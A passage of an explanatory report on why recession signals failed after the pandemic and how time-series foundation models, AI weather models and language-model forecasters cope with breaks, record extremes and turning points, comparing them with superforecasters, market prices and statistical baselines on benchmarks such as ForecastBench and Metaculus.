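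Advisor Perspectives' *Three years with five reliable recession signals, five recession scares* (2025) lists other signals. The Conference Board's index of leading indicators had fallen 18% from its peak by December 2025, consumer spending had shrunk over six months that year, and payroll growth was close to zero.

### Why so many signals failed together

If five unrelated signals each had a 20% false-alarm rate, the chance that all five would give a false alarm in the same year would be about 1 in 3,000. The real signals probably failed for related reasons. For example, the Conference Board's index includes an interest-rate spread, and higher interest rates also affect hiring, vacancies and economists' opinions. Someone who counted every signal as separate evidence would have been far too confident of a recession.

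Most explanations for the failure of recession indicators start with the pandemic. Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* (2024) attributes it to a series of disruptions to supply and demand. Unemployment, for instance, can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for work. In a labour force of 1,000 people with 36 unemployed, the unemployment rate is 3.6%. If six more people join and have not yet found jobs, the rate rises to 4.2%. If that increase lasts, it triggers the Sahm rule even though nobody has been laid off.

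In late July 2024, before the Sahm rule signalled a recession, Fortune (2024) reported Sahm's view that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were exaggerating the rise in unemployment, and that a recession was "not imminent", although the risk had grown. Her explanation is better evidence than most of the others, which commentators offered after the recession had failed to arrive. In an article excerpted in Metals Mine's *Why might this time be different?*, Sahm calls such rules "empirical regularities from the past, not laws of nature".

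Adding vacancies did not help, because they had been unusually high. According to Michaillat, there were about two vacancies per unemployed worker in 2022 and one in 2024, which is about the level of full employment. The labour market cooled as fast as in a mild recession, but from overheated to normal. In 2020 Christina and David Romer, both members of the dating committee, proposed defining a recession by how far the economy falls below normal. The slowdown would not count under that definition, but a rule that measures only the change from a recent peak can't distinguish a return to normal from a fall below it.

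The yield curve may instead have failed because investors expected inflation to fall. That expectation also leads them to accept lower long-term rates, because the central bank can cut short-term rates without a recession once inflation falls. Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz note that inflation had fallen by 6 percentage points by the end of 2023. They attribute the economy's strength to household wealth, hiring and, later, wages that rose faster than prices.

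Government spending may also explain why some warning signs are not followed by a recession. Angry Bear's *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026) combines corporate profits with real retail sales per person, and finds that both fell together only shortly before recessions, except in 1966 and one quarter of 2022. Both exceptions came during or soon after heavy government stimulus. However, the author chose this pair after looking at the record since 1953, and two exceptions are too few to confirm the explanation.

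Many recessions may have causes that economic data can't show in advance. Tyler Goodspeed, an economic historian who has studied recessions in the United States and Britain since 1700, argues in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026) that recessions are not the inevitable result of the booms before them, and that war has ended more expansions than anything else. If he is right, predicting most recessions would require predicting wars and similar shocks, and an indicator could at best show how vulnerable the economy is to them. However, Chalaux and colleagues found that credit and house prices help to predict recessions more than a year ahead, which suggests that signs of some recessions do appear in the data beforehand. All the methods they tested were much weaker that far ahead.

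## How do machine-learning models handle conditions absent from their training data?

Recession rules are based on about a dozen US recessions, so a new kind of slowdown can easily produce a false alarm. A machine-learning model trained on many series at once can learn from far more cases, because a change that has never happened in one series may have happened in thousands of others. Whether this helps depends on how closely the new conditions resemble something in the training data.

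### Learning from other series

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on many series from many fields and then apply to new series without further training. Google Research's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training data contain more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series.

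A foundation model forecasts a new series from its past values, called the context. An ordinary statistical model estimates an average or a trend from the series itself, but a foundation model's parameters stay fixed after training, so its forecast can reflect the current regime only through the pattern of values in the context.

Suppose that half of the sudden jumps in the training data were permanent and the other half were temporary, with a 50% chance of ending each month. Just after a jump, there is a 50% chance that it is permanent. If the series stays at the new level for three more months, the chance rises to about 89%. A network that forecasts the training series well must have learned something close to this rule, and it can apply the rule to a series that has never jumped before. If the training data contained no permanent jumps, nobody can say in advance what the network will forecast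 after one.

TimesFM-3 also rescales each series before processing it, so a newspaper's jump from 1,000 to 1,300 subscribers looks the same as a jump from 10 to 13. Because the model relies on the shape of the series, a record level is not in itself a new condition for it.

Data leakage, where test data also appears in the training data, makes these models hard to test. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. Only about 6% of the datasets appeared in none of the models' training data. The more reliable tests therefore use artificial series or data from after the training period.

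### Jumps in artificial series

*SynForecast*, a paper by researchers at the forecasting software company Nixtla, isolates the effect of a single break. It uses synthetic monthly seasonal series of 144 values, each paired with a copy that has one permanent jump of three standard deviations. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The seasonal no-change baseline repeats the value from the same month of the latest year. Exponential smoothing, fitted to the whole history, gives recent values more weight. NHITS is a small neural network that sees only the latest 18 months. None of the three is a foundation model.

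The table shows scaled errors, meaning the average absolute error divided by the error that the seasonal no-change baseline made in the history.

| Date of the jump | Seasonal no-change | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
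| 6 months after | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The neural network was the most accurate of the three methods when there was no jump. Six months after a jump, its error was more than twice that of exponential smoothing, because its 18-month window still included data from before the jump. Once the jump had left the window, the network's forecasts were almost as accurate as before. When the jump came after the forecast date, all three methods did about equally badly.

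Ebrahim and colleagues tested foundation models, among others, on 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes. Each series had a history of 24, 48, 96 or 200 values, and the models forecast the next 12. No model could have been trained on these series, although TimesFM-3's artificial training data include level shifts of the same general kind.

In one process, the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. A jump that large is easy to detect, so the test measures how well a method adapts to a break. The next table gives the scaled errors. ARIMA is a family of models that extends the autoregression, and software chose the specific ARIMA model for each series.

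| Length of history | No-change | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

TimesFM-3 beat the no-change baseline by 10% to 14% on the three longer histories and matched it on the shortest. It beat exponential smoothing by about 5% at most, and did worse than exponential smoothing on the shortest and longest histories.

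TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage in estimating uncertainty. The statistical methods gave ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes but contained 97% or more, because the methods treated the jump as ordinary noise. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes.

### Typical and worst cases

The other processes include seasonal series, trends and sporadic demand. For each of the 36 combinations of process and history length, Ebrahim and colleagues divided every method's error by that of the most accurate method, so the best method has a ratio of 1. The table gives each method's median and highest ratio. The last column leaves out the seasonal series with only 24 months of history.

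| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio, short seasonal series excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal no-change | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 and ARIMA performed almost equally well in the typical case, but TimesFM-3 avoided very large errors. Other foundation models did not, with worst ratios of 2.18 for the previous version of TimesFM, 2.24 for TiRex, and 2.75 and 3.06 for two of Amazon's Chronos models. All of these except the older Chronos model were within 4% of the best method in the median case, so an average score would have hidden the difference.

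ARIMA did worst on short seasonal series, where two years of data were too little for the software to identify a seasonal pattern. The seasonal no-change baseline did well there only because the researchers had set it to repeat every 12 months. In a later test, the statistical methods had to detect the pattern from the data, which weakened the baseline. The worst ratios for ARIMA and TimesFM-3 were then about equal, at 1.58 and 1.55.

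In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) take real series, strengthen one feature, such as the trend or a change of regime, and check whether a model's forecast changes by the right amount. A perfect response scores 0, and a forecast that does not react scores 1. If the true future values rise by 10 and the forecast rises by 6, the score is 0.4. On ordinary accuracy, TimesFM-3 ranked first for at least five of the eight features in each of their four test sets. When they chose models separately for each kind of series, those models forecast real data better than the model that ranked first overall.

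### Plateaus and missing cycles

Ebrahim and colleagues tested forecasts of growth that levels off, using a process that follows an S-shaped curve from 20 to 200. On histories of 48 values, the foundation model TimesFM-3 had a scaled error of 0.75 over the next 12 steps, compared with 1.08 for ARIMA and 4.24 for the no-change baseline.

The researchers then extended the forecasts to 48 steps. With histories of 200 values, the series had already flattened near 200 when the forecasts began, and it stayed there. All three foundation models in this test forecast a decline. By the last step, TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128, its predecessor's to 98 and Chronos-2's to 146. TimesFM-3's scaled error was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for a forecast of no change.

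Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. One possibility is that many series in the training data rise, slow down and then fall, as seasonal cycles and passing fashions do, while few stay on a plateau. The error resembles that of an econometric model that keeps forecasting a return to an old average, but forecasters can look up and correct the average in an econometric model, which they cannot do here.

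*SynForecast* identifies a pattern missing from its models' training data. The researchers trained two small models only on artificial series and then applied them to real hourly data. The neural network's error was 2.4 times that of the seasonal no-change baseline on short histories and 5.4 times on full ones. Real hourly series usually have a strong daily cycle, and the artificial ones had almost none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median strength of the daily cycle was 0.92 in the real series and 0.03 in the artificial ones.

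The researchers then added daily and weekly cycles to the same artificial series and retrained the models. Errors fell in all 30 repetitions, by 43% to 63%. The models were still less accurate than the baseline, partly because of how the researchers had scaled the inputs. These networks are about 1/700 the size of Chronos-2, so the size of the effect may differ in large models. A user who gives a model new series can't make this change without retraining it.

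### Real economies around COVID

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested foundation models on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. The models were Nixtla's TimeGPT and three sizes each of Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai. Each model predicted year-on-year growth one quarter ahead for the whole economy and three sectors.

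From 2020 to 2022, the average error for the whole economy was 6.4 percentage points for the no-change baseline, 5.6 for TimeGPT and 2.5 for the largest Moirai model. However, no foundation model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin at the 5% level in those years, for the whole economy or any sector, because 12 quarters are too few for a reliable test. In the calm years from 2017 to 2019, all three Moirai models beat the baseline by a significant margin for the whole economy.

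After the shock, from 2023 on, the no-change baseline ranked ahead of ARIMA, TimeGPT and all the Chronos models on average over the four series, and only Moirai ranked higher. TimeGPT's error for the whole economy was almost three times the baseline's. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues note that the models tended to overshoot just after the shock.

Moirai's results may be partly due to leakage, since the authors acknowledge that the models' training data may have included these series. A model given only past growth rates has no sign that a lockdown is coming, though it can predict part of the rebound, because a collapse in one quarter raises the annual growth rate a year later. But the largest Moirai model's error was also more than 60% lower than the no-change baseline's in the calm years, a far larger gain than foundation models achieve in tests that guard against leakage.

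In *MacroCast*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a model that can't have seen the outcomes it was tested on. They trained a network of about a million parameters on about ten million artificial series, including some with sudden steps and changes of regime. For each month of the test, they trained it further on series simulated from economic models, using only the data available in that month. The test covered 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, and the baseline was an autoregression on the latest value.

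The table shows each model's typical error divided by the autoregression's. A value below 1 means the model was more accurate. Chronos-2 received no further training, and its original training data may have included the outcomes.

| Series | MacroCast, 1 month ahead | MacroCast, 12 months | Chronos-2, 1 month ahead | Chronos-2, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 123 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
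| Payroll employment | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

MacroCast's median gain was about 3% a month ahead and nearly zero a year ahead. Payroll employment was the main exception. MacroCast's strength was its consistency, as it beat the autoregression for 86% of the series a month ahead and about 75% a year ahead.

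These results offer little evidence about breaks. Carriero and colleagues left out the forecasts for January to June 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting the comparison, and their tables don't separate recessions from expansions. They cite a study by Guerron-Quintana and others in which Chronos-2's lead over a standard econometric model was largest during crises. But Chronos-2's training data may have included those crises, and the econometric model is easier to beat in a crisis than a no-change baseline. Guerron-Quintana and others also found that training Chronos-2 further on a short sample of US data usually made its forecasts worse. They suggest that the model became too closely fitted to that sample and lost some of what it had learned from other series.

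Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on data from after their training period, forecasting 101 monthly US series from January 2025 to June 2026 using the previous 20 years of data. ARIMA had the lowest average scaled error, at 0.54, and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 beat the seasonal no-change baseline. Its average was raised by a few large errors, which it made by extending recent movements much too far. For example, it forecast that short-term interest rates, which fell during 2024, would keep falling much further than they did.

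### Weather without precedent

Weather is a harder test because the most dangerous events are often more extreme than anything in the records. Physics-based models use equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather instead learn from a reconstruction of the weather since 1979. By 2025 they beat the best physics-based models on many measures of average accuracy.

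In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues compared these two models and a Chinese one, FuXi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked at cases where heat, cold or wind broke the local record. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. The more an event exceeded the old record, the larger their errors were.

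Evaluating models only on record-breaking events creates the forecaster's dilemma, because it favours models that over-predict extremes. Comparing AI models with a physics-based model on the same events reduces this problem but does not remove it. AI weather models usually learn to minimise squared error, which favours less extreme forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, so part of the gap may come from this training objective instead of an inability to extrapolate.

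An experiment on tropical cyclones avoids this ambiguity by changing the training data. Also in 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 km/h), and two more lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers tested every version on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

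All versions of the model forecast everyday global weather about equally well. The version trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weaker storms how stronger ones develop. The versions trained without one ocean basin's strong storms had some skill in that basin, which they must have gained from storms elsewhere. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of extreme, but it shows that an average score over ordinary days can't reveal this weakness.

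TimesFM-3 can forecast a series after its first jump if it has learned from jumps in other series. Rescaling makes this easier for economic series than for weather. A newspaper with 1,300 subscribers may gain and lose readers much as one with 130 does, so the model can treat an unprecedented level as a familiar one. Scaling up a Category 2 cyclone doesn't produce a Category 5 cyclone, because the processes that strengthen and limit a storm change with its intensity. A physics-based model can calculate those changes for an unprecedented storm, though it also relies on approximations that scientists have tuned to past weather.

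## Do language-model forecasters see change coming?

Unlike a time-series model, a language model can read news, official statements and market prices, so in principle it can forecast a change before it appears in the data. By late 2026 the best forecasting systems built on language models were about as accurate, on average, as the best human forecasters. It is much less clear that they foresee change, because the main benchmarks include few surprises and combine them with ordinary questions in their rankings.

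### Parity on average

The main benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

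ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index from 0 to 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

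The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the data were compatible with equal accuracy and also with modest differences in either direction. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old, since the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

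Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison favours the humans in one way, because it scores their median forecast. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one of its members, so a fairer test would compare crowds with crowds or individuals with individuals.

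The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids comparing bots with an old human baseline. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The head-to-head score is 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

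| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The professionals' lead was no longer statistically significant in 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

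The spring result came from 99 questions. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of these, but the bots' wins were often larger. A large win can come from foreseeing an outcome that others thought unlikely or from avoiding a confident mistake, and the average score doesn't distinguish the two.

AI systems also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

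### How ForecastBench builds its questions

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, including economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia figures and counts of armed conflict. A typical question is whether a series will be higher on a future date than on the day forecasts are due. The other half are market questions about events such as elections. They come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, which supply a price or crowd forecast for each one. Epoch AI notes that the system collects new questions and outcomes every night, and that models can't have seen the answers in training because the events haven't happened yet.

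A forecaster can do well on dataset questions by using base rates. If a series has risen in 80% of past 30-day periods, an answer of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16 while that pattern lasts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. When the series turns, the same answer scores 0.64 for each period in which it falls. But a turn in one series affects only a few of the hundreds of questions, so it barely changes the average score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that language models may have an advantage on these questions, because the work is largely looking up data and calculating base rates. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions.

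The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement, since many concern novel, one-off events. Good Judgment disputes this, citing questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer from climate data.

Each entry answers a market question once. It can answer a dataset question for up to eight future dates, but it makes all of those forecasts on the same day. Nordhaus's test for slow revision needs at least two successive forecasts of the same outcome, so these data can't show whether language models absorb news gradually, as economists' consensus forecasts do.

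### Can AI beat the market price?

Market questions have an unusually strong baseline, which is each question's market price ten days before the forecasts are due. Forecasters see this price and can submit it unchanged. Doing so requires no forecasting ability, but the price reflects the opinions of everyone who traded.

In scoring a market question, the institute subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

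adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here p is the forecast, o is the outcome and m is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster who gave that price would score 0, and a negative average means the forecaster beat the market. The institute then adds back the market's average squared error (0.077 in August 2026) and converts the sum to the index.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. The table compares that score with other results on market questions.

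| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown ten days earlier | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than answering 50% to everything. Seeing the price improved their score by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better by submitting the price itself as their forecast. These models lack the search tools that the leading systems use, so the result doesn't apply to systems like Cassi's.

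Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. But that price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. On questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error. An entry that copied the older price would therefore score worse than the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 scored better than the price they were shown, and 204 scored the same or worse.

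Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a reliable win, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is weak for Cassi. The institute had singled out its system because it led on market questions, and the August data include many of the same questions. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, for a skill of 0.17. But they answered only 57 questions, all at the same time, so a single event could have decided several.

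Other evidence suggests that AI forecasts can add information to market prices even when they are no more accurate than those prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that searches the news and reconciles several forecasts, found that the system was less accurate than prices on heavily traded markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, founders of forecasting start-ups said that their systems beat prediction markets. They have products to sell, but both their claim and the benchmark result could be right, because a trader can choose to bet only on questions where the price looks wrong, while a benchmark entry has to answer every question.

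### What the market score reveals about change

Half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so traders consider them nearly settled. If an event's price is 3% and that is its true probability, the market's expected squared error is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. Even a forecaster with perfect foresight could improve on the market's error by no more than that on average. At a price of 50%, the limit is 0.25.

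If these near-certain prices are accurate and average 2.5 percentage points from 0 or 1, the near-certain half of the questions produces only about a sixth of the market's total error. A forecaster can therefore earn a good score on the questions with less certain prices, without foreseeing any event that the market priced as unlikely.

The superforecasters' 57 questions should also include fewer than one surprise, meaning a near-certain price that turned out wrong. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their lead over the market about whether they can foresee what traders don't expect. Some AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions that have since been resolved, which should include about 38 surprises. That is enough to study, but Dominus reports only how forecasters did at different price levels. On average, they did best relative to the market where the price was closest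 to 50%, possibly because they hedge on settled questions. If the price is 2% and a bot answers 15%, the bot loses about 0.02 each time the event doesn't happen.

A near-certain price can mean that traders expect a change. For example, the price of an interest-rate cut can be 97% a week before the central bank announces it. A bot that copies that price will forecast the turning point correctly, but only because traders already expected it. Good Judgment reported that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In Dominus's data, 77 of the 531 sets of forecasts with at least 50 resolved market questions had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market.

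The published index can also change without any change in forecasters' skill. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market on their own questions had not changed. The index fell because the market's average error across all questions had risen by more than a third, which lowers every entry's score. Comparing an AI system's April and August scores could therefore lead someone to mistake harder questions for a loss of ability.

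### The Federal Reserve test

Interest-rate decisions are a natural test because they follow a fixed schedule, have a clear outcome, and market probabilities are available in advance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times comparison of an AI forecasting system, market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024. The AI system was as accurate as the market, while the superforecasters beat the market. Harford, a Financial Times columnist, also reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on interest rates.

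The system's written explanations show how it matched the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its explanation from a week before the September 2025 meeting listed a tracker of futures prices and the prediction market Polymarket as its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

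The Fed left rates unchanged in July 2025 and cut them in September, which makes September a turning point in the series. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast fell below 90% before moving back towards the others. If the market was at 92% and the AI system at 88%, their squared errors were 0.006 and 0.014, both small. All three expected the cut, so their scores differ only because some were more confident than others.

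The September 2024 meeting was harder to forecast. The Fed cut rates by half a percentage point, its first cut in more than four years, after forecasters had disagreed about whether it would cut by a quarter or a half. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of the prediction market Kalshi, whose traders had leaned towards the larger cut. This was the only meeting in the study's period that other forecasters got wrong. A forecaster who gave the half-point cut a 50% chance had a squared error of 0.25, about 17 times the error of someone who gave the correct outcome 88% at a meeting like September 2025. The Financial Times test starts one meeting later, so it leaves out the decision that would have affected scores the most. The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions.

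Good Judgment also gives an example in which the market overreacted. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system tied to market trackers would have moved with the market. This is plausible, but Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose the episode after it knew the outcome. The episode also shows the value of ignoring alarming news, which is a different skill from foreseeing change, and ignoring the news would have been a mistake if the Fed had stopped.

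Superforecasters also beat the futures market in 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025, according to the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, whom Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes. Language models could not repeat this result if they were only copying market prices.

A live test ensures that a model can't already know the outcome. The economist Tara Sinclair, who co-wrote the study of the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, and her colleague Sophia Kazinnik built AI versions of the Fed's policymakers. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes a simulation run a few hours before the July 2025 meeting, using the data that the real committee would see. The AI committee voted to keep rates between 4.25% and 4.5%, as the Fed did, with some members dissenting. But the Fed had also kept rates unchanged at its previous meeting, so a no-change forecast would have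 been just as accurate. A run before a policy change would be a better test.

### Caution by design

Some of the caution of language-model forecasters comes from the people who build them. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus first asks how much time is left and what the outcome would be if nothing changed. It then asks for one scenario that leads to "no" and another that leads to "yes". Before the bot gives its probability, Metaculus reminds it that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly.

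Favoring the status quo is good advice for most questions, but at a turning point it lowers the stated probability of change when it should rise. Metaculus gave all 65 of its bots the same prompt, so comparing them can't show how much the advice helps on ordinary questions or hurts at turning points.

Developers sometimes correct for the opposite problem, where language models hedge towards 50% even when the evidence is strong. *AIA Forecaster* describes a final step that moves each probability away from 50%. One way to do this is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 96.4%, and a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%. If events that the model puts at 10% happen only 3.6% of the time, the correction is right on average. But it also lowers the small probabilities that could warn of an unlikely change, and a constant estimated in a quiet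 period could be wrong in a crisis.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a more general objection by Warren Hatch, the company's head, who called machines "backward looking by definition" when conditions are in flux. This is a competitor's opinion, and human forecasters learn from the past too. Economists with decades of experience missed nearly every recession a year ahead. De Neufville, by contrast, argues that an AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates. For a question on Ethiopia's election, one such agent read results in Amharic from the election board's documents. For another question, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

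Reading more sources should help an AI system recognise a change sooner, since the evidence is often public before anyone has put it together. It helps less with changes nobody has written about yet. De Neufville also lists weaknesses that matter more when conditions are unusual: AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters make.

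### Why a test on 2008 proves little

Researchers can collect more turning points by testing a language model on past ones, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. For example, a researcher could give a model the data and news of December 2007 and ask for the probability of a recession. But the model was trained on thousands of later accounts of the financial crisis, so if it answers 90%, nobody can tell whether it inferred this from the data it was given or recalled the outcome.

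In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall the exact values of major economic indicators from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date did not prevent this. Removing names and dates from the text did not reliably prevent it either, because the models could often work out the missing details from small clues.

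Leakage is worse for turning points than for ordinary periods. People have written far more about the autumn of 2008 than about an uneventful quarter in 2005, so a model is more likely to have learned from its training data what happened in 2008. A test on past events could therefore show high skill at turning points and ordinary skill elsewhere, the reverse of the usual human record, even if the model had no forecasting ability.

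Even if it forgot the dates, a model trained on recent text would still have the benefit of hindsight, because it has also learned that falling house prices can bring down banks around the world. Few forecasters gave this possibility much weight in 2007, so a model that warns of a crisis for this reason is using knowledge that came from the crisis itself.

Tests that start after the training data ends avoid most of these problems. The Financial Times used such controls, which probably explains why its test starts as late as November 2024. Search tools can still leak information, since a web page with an old date may contain later edits, and a search engine may rank old pages higher because of what happened afterwards. Live questions remove this risk, but researchers have to wait for the answers. Forecasting recessions a year ahead yields only one result a year, so live testing alone would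 take decades to cover many recessions.

### A test for foreseeing change

ForecastBench and Metaculus break down their results by question source or type, but these breakdowns don't show how well forecasters did when the status quo changed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

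Scoring only the questions in which something changed would reward forecasters who always predict change. To avoid this, an evaluator can define the status quo for each question in advance and, on the day of the forecast, record the market's probability that it will change. The evaluator then groups the questions by that probability and scores every question in each group, whether or not anything changed.

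Suppose one group contains 1,000 questions to which the market gives a 5% chance of change, and 50 of them end in change. The table compares four hypothetical bots. The alert bot gives a 30% chance of change to 100 questions, 30 of which end in change, and a 2.2% chance to the other 900, 20 of which end in change.

| Bot | Brier score, all 1,000 questions | Skill against market price | Average probability given to the 50 changes |
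|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the market price (5%) | 0.0475 | 0 | 5% |
| Always answers 0% | 0.0500 | −0.05 | 0% |
| Alert | 0.0406 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Always answers 30% | 0.1100 | −1.32 | 30% |

Only the alert bot has information that the market lacks, and it has the best Brier score. The bot that always answers 30% leads only in the last column, which covers the changes alone.

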